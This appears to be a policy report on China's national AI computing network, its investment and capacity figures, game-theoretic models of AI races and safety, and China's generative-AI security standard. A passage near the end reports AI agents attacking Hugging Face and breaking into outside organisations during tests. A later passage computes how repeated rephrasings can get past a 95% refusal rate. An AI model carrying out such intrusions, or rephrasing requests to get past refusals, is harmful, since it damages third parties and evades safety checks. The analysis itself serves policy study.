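Liu reports that Chinese tests of training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single site. If that holds for large models on thousands of chips, China could train a frontier model across several medium-sized centres, and American limits on chips would constrain it less. A test with a small model or a few chips would be much weaker evidence of this. Liu is chief scientist at a laboratory that works on such networks, so independent confirmation would be useful.

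Much of the scheduling technology is still new. As late as February 2025, MIIT was inviting companies to develop a system by 2026 that could manage at least five data centres together, according to CSET's translation of its notice. The business arrangements are also unsettled. China Mobile's product manager told People's Daily that the industry still has to work out whether it needs a single scheduling authority and how the centres' owners should share the income.

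### Cheaper computing for small firms

Computing vouchers, usually issued by a city or provincial government, are one way to pursue the five-year plan's aim of cheaper computing for small firms. For example, a start-up that needs 100,000 yuan of processor time and qualifies for a 30% voucher pays an approved data centre 70,000 yuan, and the government pays the rest.

Vouchers subsidise the data centres as well as the start-ups. A local government that has supported an underused centre can use vouchers to find it customers, and may restrict the vouchers to local centres. That would work against the national network, which is meant to send each job wherever it runs best.

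Small firms can also shop for computing on a national service platform. By September 2026 it had more than 10,000 business users and 200 suppliers, according to Xinhua. That is a respectable start, but the users are a tiny fraction of China's tens of millions of companies.

### Two trillion, four trillion or 3.8 trillion yuan

Three figures for investment up to 2030 appeared within three months in 2026. They measure different things, though news reports often treat them as versions of the same number.

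| Amount | Origin | Coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, June | Data centres in a state-led network, without private firms' own spending | Draft |
| 4 trillion yuan | NDRC spokesman, July, citing unnamed institutions | New direct investment in the computing network, mostly by companies | Forecast |
| 3.8 trillion yuan | MIIT plan, September | All information infrastructure, including telecoms networks and satellites | Official planning indicator |

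Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* cites sources who said that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a $295 billion plan for linked data centres. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would run most of the centres, and the network should be connected by 2028. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. Adding the power grid could bring the total to at least $735 billion. The sources said the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change. The NDRC and the Ministry of Finance did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

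The requirement that at least 80% of the technology come from Chinese suppliers is in the same draft, so it is a reported intention rather than a published rule. It seems looser than the November 2025 order, which reportedly required new state-funded centres to use only domestic AI chips. But the 80% applies to technology in general, so both could be true if the foreign 20% is equipment other than AI chips. MIIT's published plan is milder and calls for more work on adapting data centres to domestic chips, according to Lianhe Zaobao.

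Some centres already exceed 80%. *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (刘, 2026) reports an NDRC statement that 60,000 Chinese AI chips were running at a state supercomputing site in Zhengzhou in July. In August, state television reported that a cluster of 100,000 chips, all Chinese, had begun operating there.

The 4 trillion yuan estimate comes from the NDRC's news conference on 31 July. The spokesman, Jiang Yi, attributed it to "relevant institutions" and said companies would make most of the investment, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026). This looks inconsistent with Bloomberg's account of a network financed mainly by government debt. The 2 trillion yuan may be the state-led part of a larger total, or the NDRC may have wanted to present the network as less of a state project. Nine days after Bloomberg's report, another spokesperson had said that market forces would play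 the decisive role, according to Zhang's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). The companies include the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom, so investment by companies can still be state investment.

A rough calculation supports the first explanation. To reach its 2030 target, China must add computing power equal to about 8.3 million H100s. A budget of 2 trillion yuan would allow about $36,000 for each H100 equivalent, and 4 trillion would allow about $71,000. By the measure used in American export rules, two Ascend 950DTs roughly equal one H100. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the two chips would cost $40,000, excluding buildings, power and networking. Two trillion yuan therefore looks too small to pay for the whole target and 4 trillion looks about right, although chip prices could fall a lot by 2030.

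MIIT's 3.8 trillion yuan is the only one of the three figures that appears in a published plan. The plan lists it beside 3.7 trillion for 2025, presumably the total for the previous five years. If so, MIIT expects spending on information infrastructure to rise by less than 3% while intelligent computing capacity grows sixfold. Telecoms companies may be moving money from mobile networks to computing. The indicator may also leave out much of what technology companies such as Alibaba spend, which would explain why MIIT's total for all information infrastructure is smaller than the NDRC's forecast for computing alone.

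None of these sums is directly comparable to the $725 billion that Bloomberg says leading American technology companies are setting aside for AI in 2026. The Chinese draft comes to about $59 billion a year, but it leaves out spending by China's private companies, and data centres cost less to build in China. Even allowing for both differences, American companies are spending far more.

### What the capacity figures mean

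Official figures for intelligent computing capacity have risen quickly. The September figure below comes from an industry conference covered in 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), and the others come from government bodies or state media.

| Date | Capacity in EFLOPS | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | – |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | about 150% |
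| June 2026 | 2,185 | 177% |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | 146% |
| 2030 target | 9,800 | – |

An H100 peaks at about 0.99 petaflops in dense 16-bit arithmetic, where "dense" means the chip does every multiplication. (Manufacturers sometimes quote a figure twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip half of them.) At that rate, 2,185 exaflops is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s, or 1.1 million if officials were counting 8-bit operations. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese firms to have access to about one million H100 equivalents overseas by the end of 2026. With 2.2 million at home, the overseas share would be about 31%. That is close to Sigrid Wang's estimate of 30%, which is mild evidence that officials were counting 16-bit operations.

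Even then, China doesn't have the practical equivalent of 2.2 million H100s. Large training runs commonly reach 30% to 50% of peak speed, even on H100s, and Chinese chips probably reach a smaller share where their software is less mature. Many chips also stand idle, and others are in groups too small for large jobs. If, for illustration, half the chips were busy at any time and reached three-quarters of the share of peak speed that H100s do, what equals 2.2 million H100s on paper would do the work of about 830,000 busy ones.

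The growth rates also imply a large increase in late 2025. Working backwards from the September 2026 figure gives about 1,054 exaflops in September 2025. China would then have added some 540 exaflops in the last three months of 2025, more than in any of the next three quarters. The fourteenth five-year plan ended that December, so local governments may have hurried to finish or register projects. Alternatively, the counting method may have changed.

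To reach 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030, China has to add about 420 exaflops every quarter from June 2026, slightly more than the 407 it added in the third quarter of 2026. The target seems less demanding as a growth rate, because it requires about 40% a year after a year of 177% growth. If the 177% rate continued, China would reach the target around the end of 2027. The quarterly figure is the better guide to difficulty because factories produce a certain number of chips a month, not a percentage of the existing stock.

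### Idle centres and a shortage of chips

Chinese officials and scientists openly discuss waste in the system. Liu writes that a large total capacity does not guarantee effective use and that China needs to use its western centres more. CSET's translators explain that reducing overcapacity is one aim of MIIT's computing policy. The ministry's 2025 notice set a goal of raising chip utilisation by at least 50% for some inference work. Xi warned against disorderly expansion on a visit to Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, on 16 October 2026.

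Kendra Schaefer's account of local governments building to meet targets explains part of the problem. An official can get credit for opening a data centre whether or not anyone uses it. She adds in the DigiChina forum that small, scattered centres compete for the same scarce chips as the large cloud companies and run them less efficiently. She also cites a Chinese state-backed think tank's figures for the "cloud utilization rate", which are 28% in China and 60% in the United States. In context the rate seems to measure how far organisations have moved to cloud services, so it shouldn't be read as evidence that 72% of China's chips are idle.

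Another cause is the mixture of chips. Code tuned for one maker's chips can run badly on another's, so a centre with 2,000 chips from each of five makers cannot simply offer a customer 10,000. In its notice, MIIT therefore asks for software that hides the differences between chips, and a national standards committee has issued nine technical documents for the network. Beijing's preference for domestic chips adds to this work. Nine types of Chinese AI chip passed an official security review in May 2026, and a customer might encounter any of them.

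Some spare capacity is deliberate. The first task in MIIT's new plan is to build infrastructure "moderately ahead" of demand, a phrase the Hangzhou government translates as "moderate overcapacity". Pan Helin, an economist who advises the ministry, told a Chinese newspaper that building should follow real needs, to avoid duplication and idle resources. He also expects a shortage of computing servers until 2030. Idle capacity and a shortage can coexist, because the idle chips may be too old or too scattered for the developers who need computing power.

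Defenders of the scheme reply that scheduling and rising demand are already correcting the problem. Xinhua points out that Chinese models were the most used for 15 consecutive weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. This is good evidence of demand for the models but weaker evidence for Chinese data centres, since anyone can run an open-weight model on computers elsewhere. The American rule of November 2026 may do more to fill Chinese centres, because firms that lose overseas capacity will have to look for it at home.

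Demand is also moving towards inference, which scattered centres can do. According to the September conference, 52 Chinese centres had more than 10,000 AI chips each. Liu Wenqiang, of a research centre for the information industry, forecast there that inference would make up 85% of AI computing by 2030. If he is right, today's badly placed centres may become more useful. However, the ministry's main target still measures how much computing China installs rather than how much it uses, which gives local officials a reason to overbuild.

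### The monitoring system

Scheduling requires knowing where computing capacity is, what type it is and how much of it is in use. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs a test platform meant to show this, using information it collects in real time. According to People's Daily, the platform covered 1,370 exaflops in June 2026, about 72% of China's intelligent computing capacity, including the ten national clusters and some centres outside the hubs.

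The 72% appears to be a share of the total at the end of March. The same 1,370 exaflops would be only 63% of the June total, so the laboratory has to keep adding centres to maintain its coverage. The hubs alone held more than 80% of capacity, so some centres in hub regions must also be missing from the system. Bloomberg noted that it was unclear how the state network would work alongside the data centres of Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies, which matter most for frontier AI.

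Seeing a centre's workload doesn't give the laboratory control over it. A record that 5,000 chips are busy also doesn't show whether they are training a language model or forecasting the weather. The November plan calls for a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing, which would give the government more influence if owners had to join. Such a platform might also help to verify an international agreement on AI, if it recorded the relevant information and other countries had reason to trust it.

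### Who gets the computing, and on what terms

The network is designed to serve hospitals, factories, film studios, start-ups and public services. Urgent jobs run first, and the scheduling of other jobs depends largely on price and chip type. Leading AI developers have mostly relied on clusters they own or rent directly. Moonshot preferred overseas providers for its training, which suggests that the national network did not yet offer what a frontier developer needs.

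None of the official plans or state media accounts described here sets or reports a safety condition for access to the computing, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting a large training run or showing that the developer can keep control of the system. The 2025 notice lists security among its six areas, but this covers reliable operation, secure connections between centres, and protection of models against data leaks and malicious instructions. An individual centre or a city's voucher scheme could still set its own terms, and developers of public AI services have to follow the CAC's rules wherever they train.

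American practice is not obviously stricter, since companies don't normally have to pass a test for dangerous abilities before renting a cluster from an American cloud provider. But the Chinese state plans and finances much of this computing and, through the telecoms companies, rents it out, so it could introduce such a requirement more easily than the American government could. Cheap computing could also help with safety, because testing a model takes processor time, but whether developers use it for that depends on what they expect to gain.

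## Does a technology race reward cutting safety work?

A developer with spare processor time can use it to test its current model or to build a stronger one. If a competitor is close behind, the developer may lose its lead by spending time on testing. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when a race like this makes developers careless. Their work suggests that state support could make AI more dangerous even if no official told a laboratory to skip a test, though much depends on the assumptions.

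### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. At a safety level of 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

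A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity in this sense measures how much worse a government considers a rival's safe win than its own, as a fraction of how much worse it considers a disaster. Suppose it values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a disaster at −4. The rival's win is 1 unit worse than its own and a disaster is 5 units worse, so enmity is 1/5, or 0.2. A government that comes to fear disaster more therefore has lower enmity, even if it likes its rival no better.

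Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The laggard can respond in two ways:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, so the laggard expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes up for its lower capability. Its AI is then safe with a probability of about *s* − Δ, and its own safe victory is worth 1, so it expects about *s* − Δ.

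Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *es* > Δ, or *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore stays in front as long as its safety is no higher than its lead divided by enmity. It has no reason to go lower, because extra safety improves its chance of a good result. If the lead is larger than enmity, the leader can choose complete safety and still stay in front.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
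|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |

The trailing team never wins this version of the race, but its willingness to take risks limits how careful the leader can be. Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because a close second becomes more likely. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. With two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, it would be 50%.

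### Subsidies and chip controls in the model

By this reasoning, Chinese state support raises the danger if it brings a Chinese team closer to an American leader. If enmity is 0.5 and subsidised computing cuts the American lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, because the American team has to drop some of its precautions to stay in front.

American chip controls work in the opposite direction. If they widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. This is probably the best safety argument for the controls, but it assumes that they don't increase enmity. If they also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the benefit disappears. Nobody has measured enmity between the two governments, though the controls are clearly a grievance. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a national AI conference that countries should oppose "overstretching the national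 security concept" in AI. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) describes this as a veiled jab at American chip policy.

In the model, the danger does not depend on which country leads. If state support carried a Chinese team far past its American rivals, the danger would fall again, and the Chinese team could be careful without losing its lead.

### Who is racing, and for what

The model's "teams" may be companies rather than countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a later model of a two-player race, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too. This matters because the leader's safety depends on its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, and a Chinese one has 0.6, so the lead is 0.05. Controls that push the Chinese company down to 0.4 don't change that lead,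 and neither does Chinese state support until the Chinese company passes 0.85. Chinese researchers told Mint that they trail American laboratories by months or more, so the real race may resemble this example.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but an American company may mind losing to another American company much less than a Chinese company would. If enmity differs, each rival places a separate limit on how careful the leader can be, and the leader has to stay within the lowest. If the American rival is 0.05 behind with enmity 0.1, its limit is 0.5. If the Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with enmity 1, its limit is 0.3, so the leader is constrained by the Chinese company even though it is in third place. The case for chip controls as a safety measure is therefore stronger if Chinese developers, or the officials behind them, would take much greater risks to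 avoid losing.

Winning may also be less final than Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes. In that model, a leader that is sure to win gains nothing by going further ahead, so it uses its whole lead for safety work. Real companies earn money throughout the race and can always earn more by being further ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such companies. Each can change its speed at any time, and its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and when the leading company's capability gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

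Fudenberg and Koh find that whether companies race depends on how likely a disaster is. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone), and the companies follow a strategy of "pacing", in which the leader stops and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what the companies expect of each other. The companies care only about their own profits, so self-interest can produce restraint without a treaty, but only if the danger is large and the companies believe it is.

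### Whether safety costs speed

In the 2013 model, every precaution slows a team down. Some safety work does compete directly with progress, because both need the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a scenario in which three laboratories each use half their computing to make models more capable and 5% for safety. In 18 months they go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Forcing every laboratory to devote 25% to safety reduces that chance to 53.6%. A common limit on their research computing lengthens the transition to 69 months and reduces the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

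Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 75% as the top of a range. The percentages aren't forecasts, and the comparison between the two policies is more useful. In his model, safety knowledge keeps accumulating while capability research slows, so time helps more than a larger safety budget. A laboratory could keep its safety team fully staffed and still make the race more dangerous by moving too fast for the team's work to catch up.

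Other precautions may barely slow development, or may even save time. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and attract investment, though the evidence comes largely from research into environmental rules, which is only a rough guide to AI. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix some safety faults, because an AI agent that ignores instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. The race mainly threatens precautions that customers don't notice, such as delaying a training run or testing for an ability that nobody has asked for.

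### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that transparency helps sustain restraint. In their model, a company that hides its best systems for a while can break an understanding to go slowly and build a larger lead before anyone responds.

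The two results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once, whereas companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other and adjust, which is closer to how AI development works. This also gives the United States and China a reason to learn more about each other's progress, provided that each can make good use of the information.

Open publication could change the race more radically. Gan calculates that if all laboratories published every research finding immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead by moving faster. The Chinese government encourages developers to release open-weight models, but this falls well short of full, immediate publication because releases are delayed, developers keep some research private, and a model's weights do not fully reveal how it was made. Leading laboratories could also keep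 racing in private if only those behind them published.

### When sharing safety technology backfires

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that sharing techniques for making AI safer does not always make rival countries safer. They model states that must choose between using a risky technology now and waiting until they know how to control it. If the states are holding back from the riskiest technology, making it somewhat safer gives them a reason to use it. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel the benefit of the safety improvement or leave everyone worse off.

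For example, suppose two armed forces each have a powerful AI system with a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Both think that risk is too high, so they use a weaker system with a 5% chance. Then one discovers a fix that lowers the 20% to 12%, and shares it. If 12% is low enough to tempt them, both switch to the powerful system, and the risk from each rises from 5% to 12%. A fix that lowered the risk to 2% would have made everyone safer. Any improvement would also have made everyone safer if both sides had already been using the powerful system.

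Sharing a partial safety fix can be dangerous if it leads states to use a system they would otherwise leave alone. Sharing a test for dangerous abilities seems less likely to backfire, because a test can give a state a reason not to use a system. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) also describes a bargain that can prevent a race, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the bargain because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

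*Safety Not Guaranteed* also complicates the case for keeping a rival behind. When competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. When hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it risks using technology it does not yet understand, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In that case, chip controls that held China slightly behind could be more dangerous than either parity or a very large lead. This result cannot arise in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a smaller lead never makes anyone safer.

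### What Beijing wants from AI

Most of these models assume that both sides want to be first. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points out that American talk of a race rests on the same assumption. Specialists disagree about whether China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). If its leaders mainly want AI in factories and hospitals, they have less to gain from finishing first and less reason to take risks.

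Plenty of evidence supports the economic reading. RAND found it in the government's targets for 2030, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds it in companies' behaviour. Chinese developers compete on efficiency, number of users, and putting AI into physical products. Few talk about AGI as a turning point in history. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reports that officials concentrate on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a shared AGI race powerful but misleading.

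The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which promotes AI across the economy, never mentions AGI. That omission is weak evidence that the government is indifferent to AGI, though it is often cited as such. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke explains that the plan leaves AGI out because the government puts more emphasis on spreading the technology, but he adds that it doesn't mention chips either. The government obviously cares about chips, since it has spent ten years and a great deal of money on them.

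The best evidence on the other side is the wording of the fifteenth five-year plan. When the government used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2017, it could plausibly have meant "general-purpose AI". The 2026 plan lists it separately from general-purpose large models, so it now seems to mean something more ambitious, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* goes further and describes frontier research and economic use as two halves of one policy, in which the research secures Chinese control of general AI and the economic use pays for that research and wins public support.

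Calling AGI "central" seems too strong. The plan commits the government only to exploring paths towards AGI, and Business Standard's *Beyond AI* lists quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and 6G alongside AGI. The evidence fits a government that wants wide use of AI now and to be able to build AGI if it turns out to be possible.

Private ambitions may matter more than the plan's wording. Brookings names two exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who run two of China's most important developers. Cheap computing that the state provides for industrial reasons could help such companies pursue AGI on their own initiative. American laboratories also respond to what they believe about China, so they may give up precautions needlessly if they wrongly think it is racing to build AGI.

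### Fear of disaster

How much each government fears a disaster matters as much as how much it wants the prize. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. Unlike earlier critics of a pause, who treat racing as every state's best choice, they find four possible situations:

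- Both states pause, because each thinks catastrophe would be far worse than losing.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would pause if they could trust the other to do the same.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake and worries less about catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues believe that growing fear of catastrophe is making a mutual pause more likely. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The poll they rely on most surveyed Americans and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

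Reports from China suggest that the fourth situation is closer to the truth. Chinese officials acknowledge in safety documents that people could lose control of AI. But some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that the threat seemed distant, and Mint concluded that China would not slow down while it was behind. One possible explanation, from Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, is that people at American laboratories work with more advanced systems and so may see more dangerous behaviour. If she is right, Chinese developers should become more cautious as their models improve. That would be a drawback of chip controls, since keeping China behind may also delay the experience that would make its developers careful.

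### "Beat China" as an argument against regulation

The race has influenced American policy at least as openly as Chinese policy. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation, which never became law. According to Abiri, the ban's supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it.

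Companies made similar arguments. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The Wire China reports that American AI companies have cited the race with China when asking for new energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. They would want all of these things even if China had no AI industry. This is a reason to ask for evidence that a particular rule would cause the United States to lose its lead, though it doesn't make the companies' argument wrong.

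Claims that China is racing to build superintelligence sometimes rest on thin evidence. When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues recount that the think tank cited Eddie Wu's roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment as proof of Chinese intentions. The sum appears to be Alibaba's 380 billion yuan budget for AI and computing infrastructure in general, most of which would be useful to an online retailer and cloud company with no interest in superintelligence.

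Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". His main objection is that leads in AI don't last. He cites a measured performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that the speed gained from deregulation is soon lost. He is arguing a case, and the same figures could frighten a policymaker into deregulating faster. Both reactions can make sense under the 2013 model. As its lead shrinks, the leader is more tempted to drop precautions, but if both countries drop them, neither gets further ahead and both face more risk.

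The documents on Chinese computing described so far contain nothing this explicit. Chinese officials call AI a battleground and want to catch up, but they have not generally presented safety rules as the obstacle. American politicians and executives have repeatedly done so in public.

### Weakened pledges and voluntary pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its safety policy in a way that closely matches the 2013 model. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is easy to defend for one company acting alone, because if one of several close rivals pauses, it may only put a less careful company in front. But if every company adopted the same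 rule, none of them would pause in a close race, which is when the danger is highest in the model.

Events later that year fit the model less well. In July OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it afterwards paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, halted external cyber evaluations and, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a release planned for October.

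A company that cared only about winning would not have paused work with competitors close behind. One explanation is that the models leave out harms to a company that come before any final catastrophe, such as lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Another, from Fudenberg and Koh, is that slowing down is in a company's own interest once the danger looks large enough. The pauses also put the companies at little competitive disadvantage. Those with a known length lasted weeks and covered only some of the work, and two leading companies slowed down at about the same time. The pauses show that American laboratories will give up some speed after a serious incident, despite Chinese competition. It is still unknown whether any of them would give up a leading position.

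Some company leaders have asked for a common limit on the pace of AI development. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to help develop the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

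Gan's model supports the case for a common speed limit. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the safety benefit than it would under a common limit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan calculates that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from moving faster. An American speed limit would do more, but Chinese developers could ignore it unless their own government agreed to a similar limit.

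## China's AI safety rules and their exemptions

China controls which AI models the public can use, but does not limit how fast its developers train new ones. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

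### A new chatbot, step by step

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which almost certainly includes a general chatbot. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company has to pass the assessment before launch. The filing therefore works much like a licence.

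The details of the assessment are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. An English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), makes it possible to follow the start-up through the process:

1. Check the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, staff examine a random sample. If more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use the source. They filter everything they do collect and check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, of which 96% must be acceptable.
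2. Write the test. The start-up needs at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, in every language the chatbot supports, and has to update them at least once a month.
3. Test the answers. Staff draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the model's answers themselves. They also run at least 1,000 through keyword or classification software. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
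4. Test the refusals. The start-up writes 500 questions the chatbot must refuse and 500 it must answer, and tries at least 300 of each. The chatbot has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.
5. File with the regulator and, once approved, launch.
6. Keep watching. Staff monitor what users type, handle complaints, suspend users who repeatedly enter banned content, and assess the model again after any important update.

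The chatbot must answer some questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by teaching its model to avoid politics altogether.

The start-up does most of this work itself, including writing the questions. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods to check the results, and Article 19 of the Measures lets officials inspect a provider and ask about its training data and algorithms. The standard sets no penalty for a low score. The start-up can retrain the model and try again, but it must complete the filing before it launches. If it launches without doing so, Article 21 lets officials warn it, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

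CSET says it is unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because competition among Chinese developers is "cutthroat" and they update their models so quickly. Race models describe this kind of pressure. Developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax also helped to write the test, along with China Mobile and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies in many industries help to draft technical standards, and they know their products better than officials do, but drafting gives them a say in how hard the test is.

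### What the test covers

The 31 risks fall into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 20 |
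| Sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870.

None of the 31 risks is about helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, or about people losing control of the system. Some questions about weapons might fit under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", and a careful company could use some of its 870 spare questions on weapons, but it doesn't have to. The standard's cybersecurity provisions, such as required checks for hidden back doors, mostly protect the model from attackers and do much less to prevent the model from harming people.

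The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the drafters' English title for the standard uses "security". An official promise of AI *anquan* may therefore refer to preventing data leaks or banned political content, though a foreign reader could easily take it as a promise about catastrophic risk.

Adding weapons as a 32nd risk would not be enough, because the 90% pass rate applies to all the answers together. Fifty questions on one risk make up 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank. A chatbot that answered everything else well could therefore be expected to pass even if it gave a bad answer to every question on four such risks.

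A 90% or 95% standard is reasonable for offensive content, since one bad answer usually does limited harm, but a single useful answer about weapons may be all that a user needs. If a chatbot refuses dangerous requests 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 14 phrasings of the same request has about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a well-trained model may refuse some requests every time, but the standard does not measure whether it does.

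Researchers close to the Chinese government do study more serious dangers. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, published an evaluation of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two of them high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to write complete attack code, which developers don't have to test to meet the national standard.

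### Which documents are binding

Chinese policy does recognise the risks missing from the test, but mostly in documents that nobody is legally obliged to follow.

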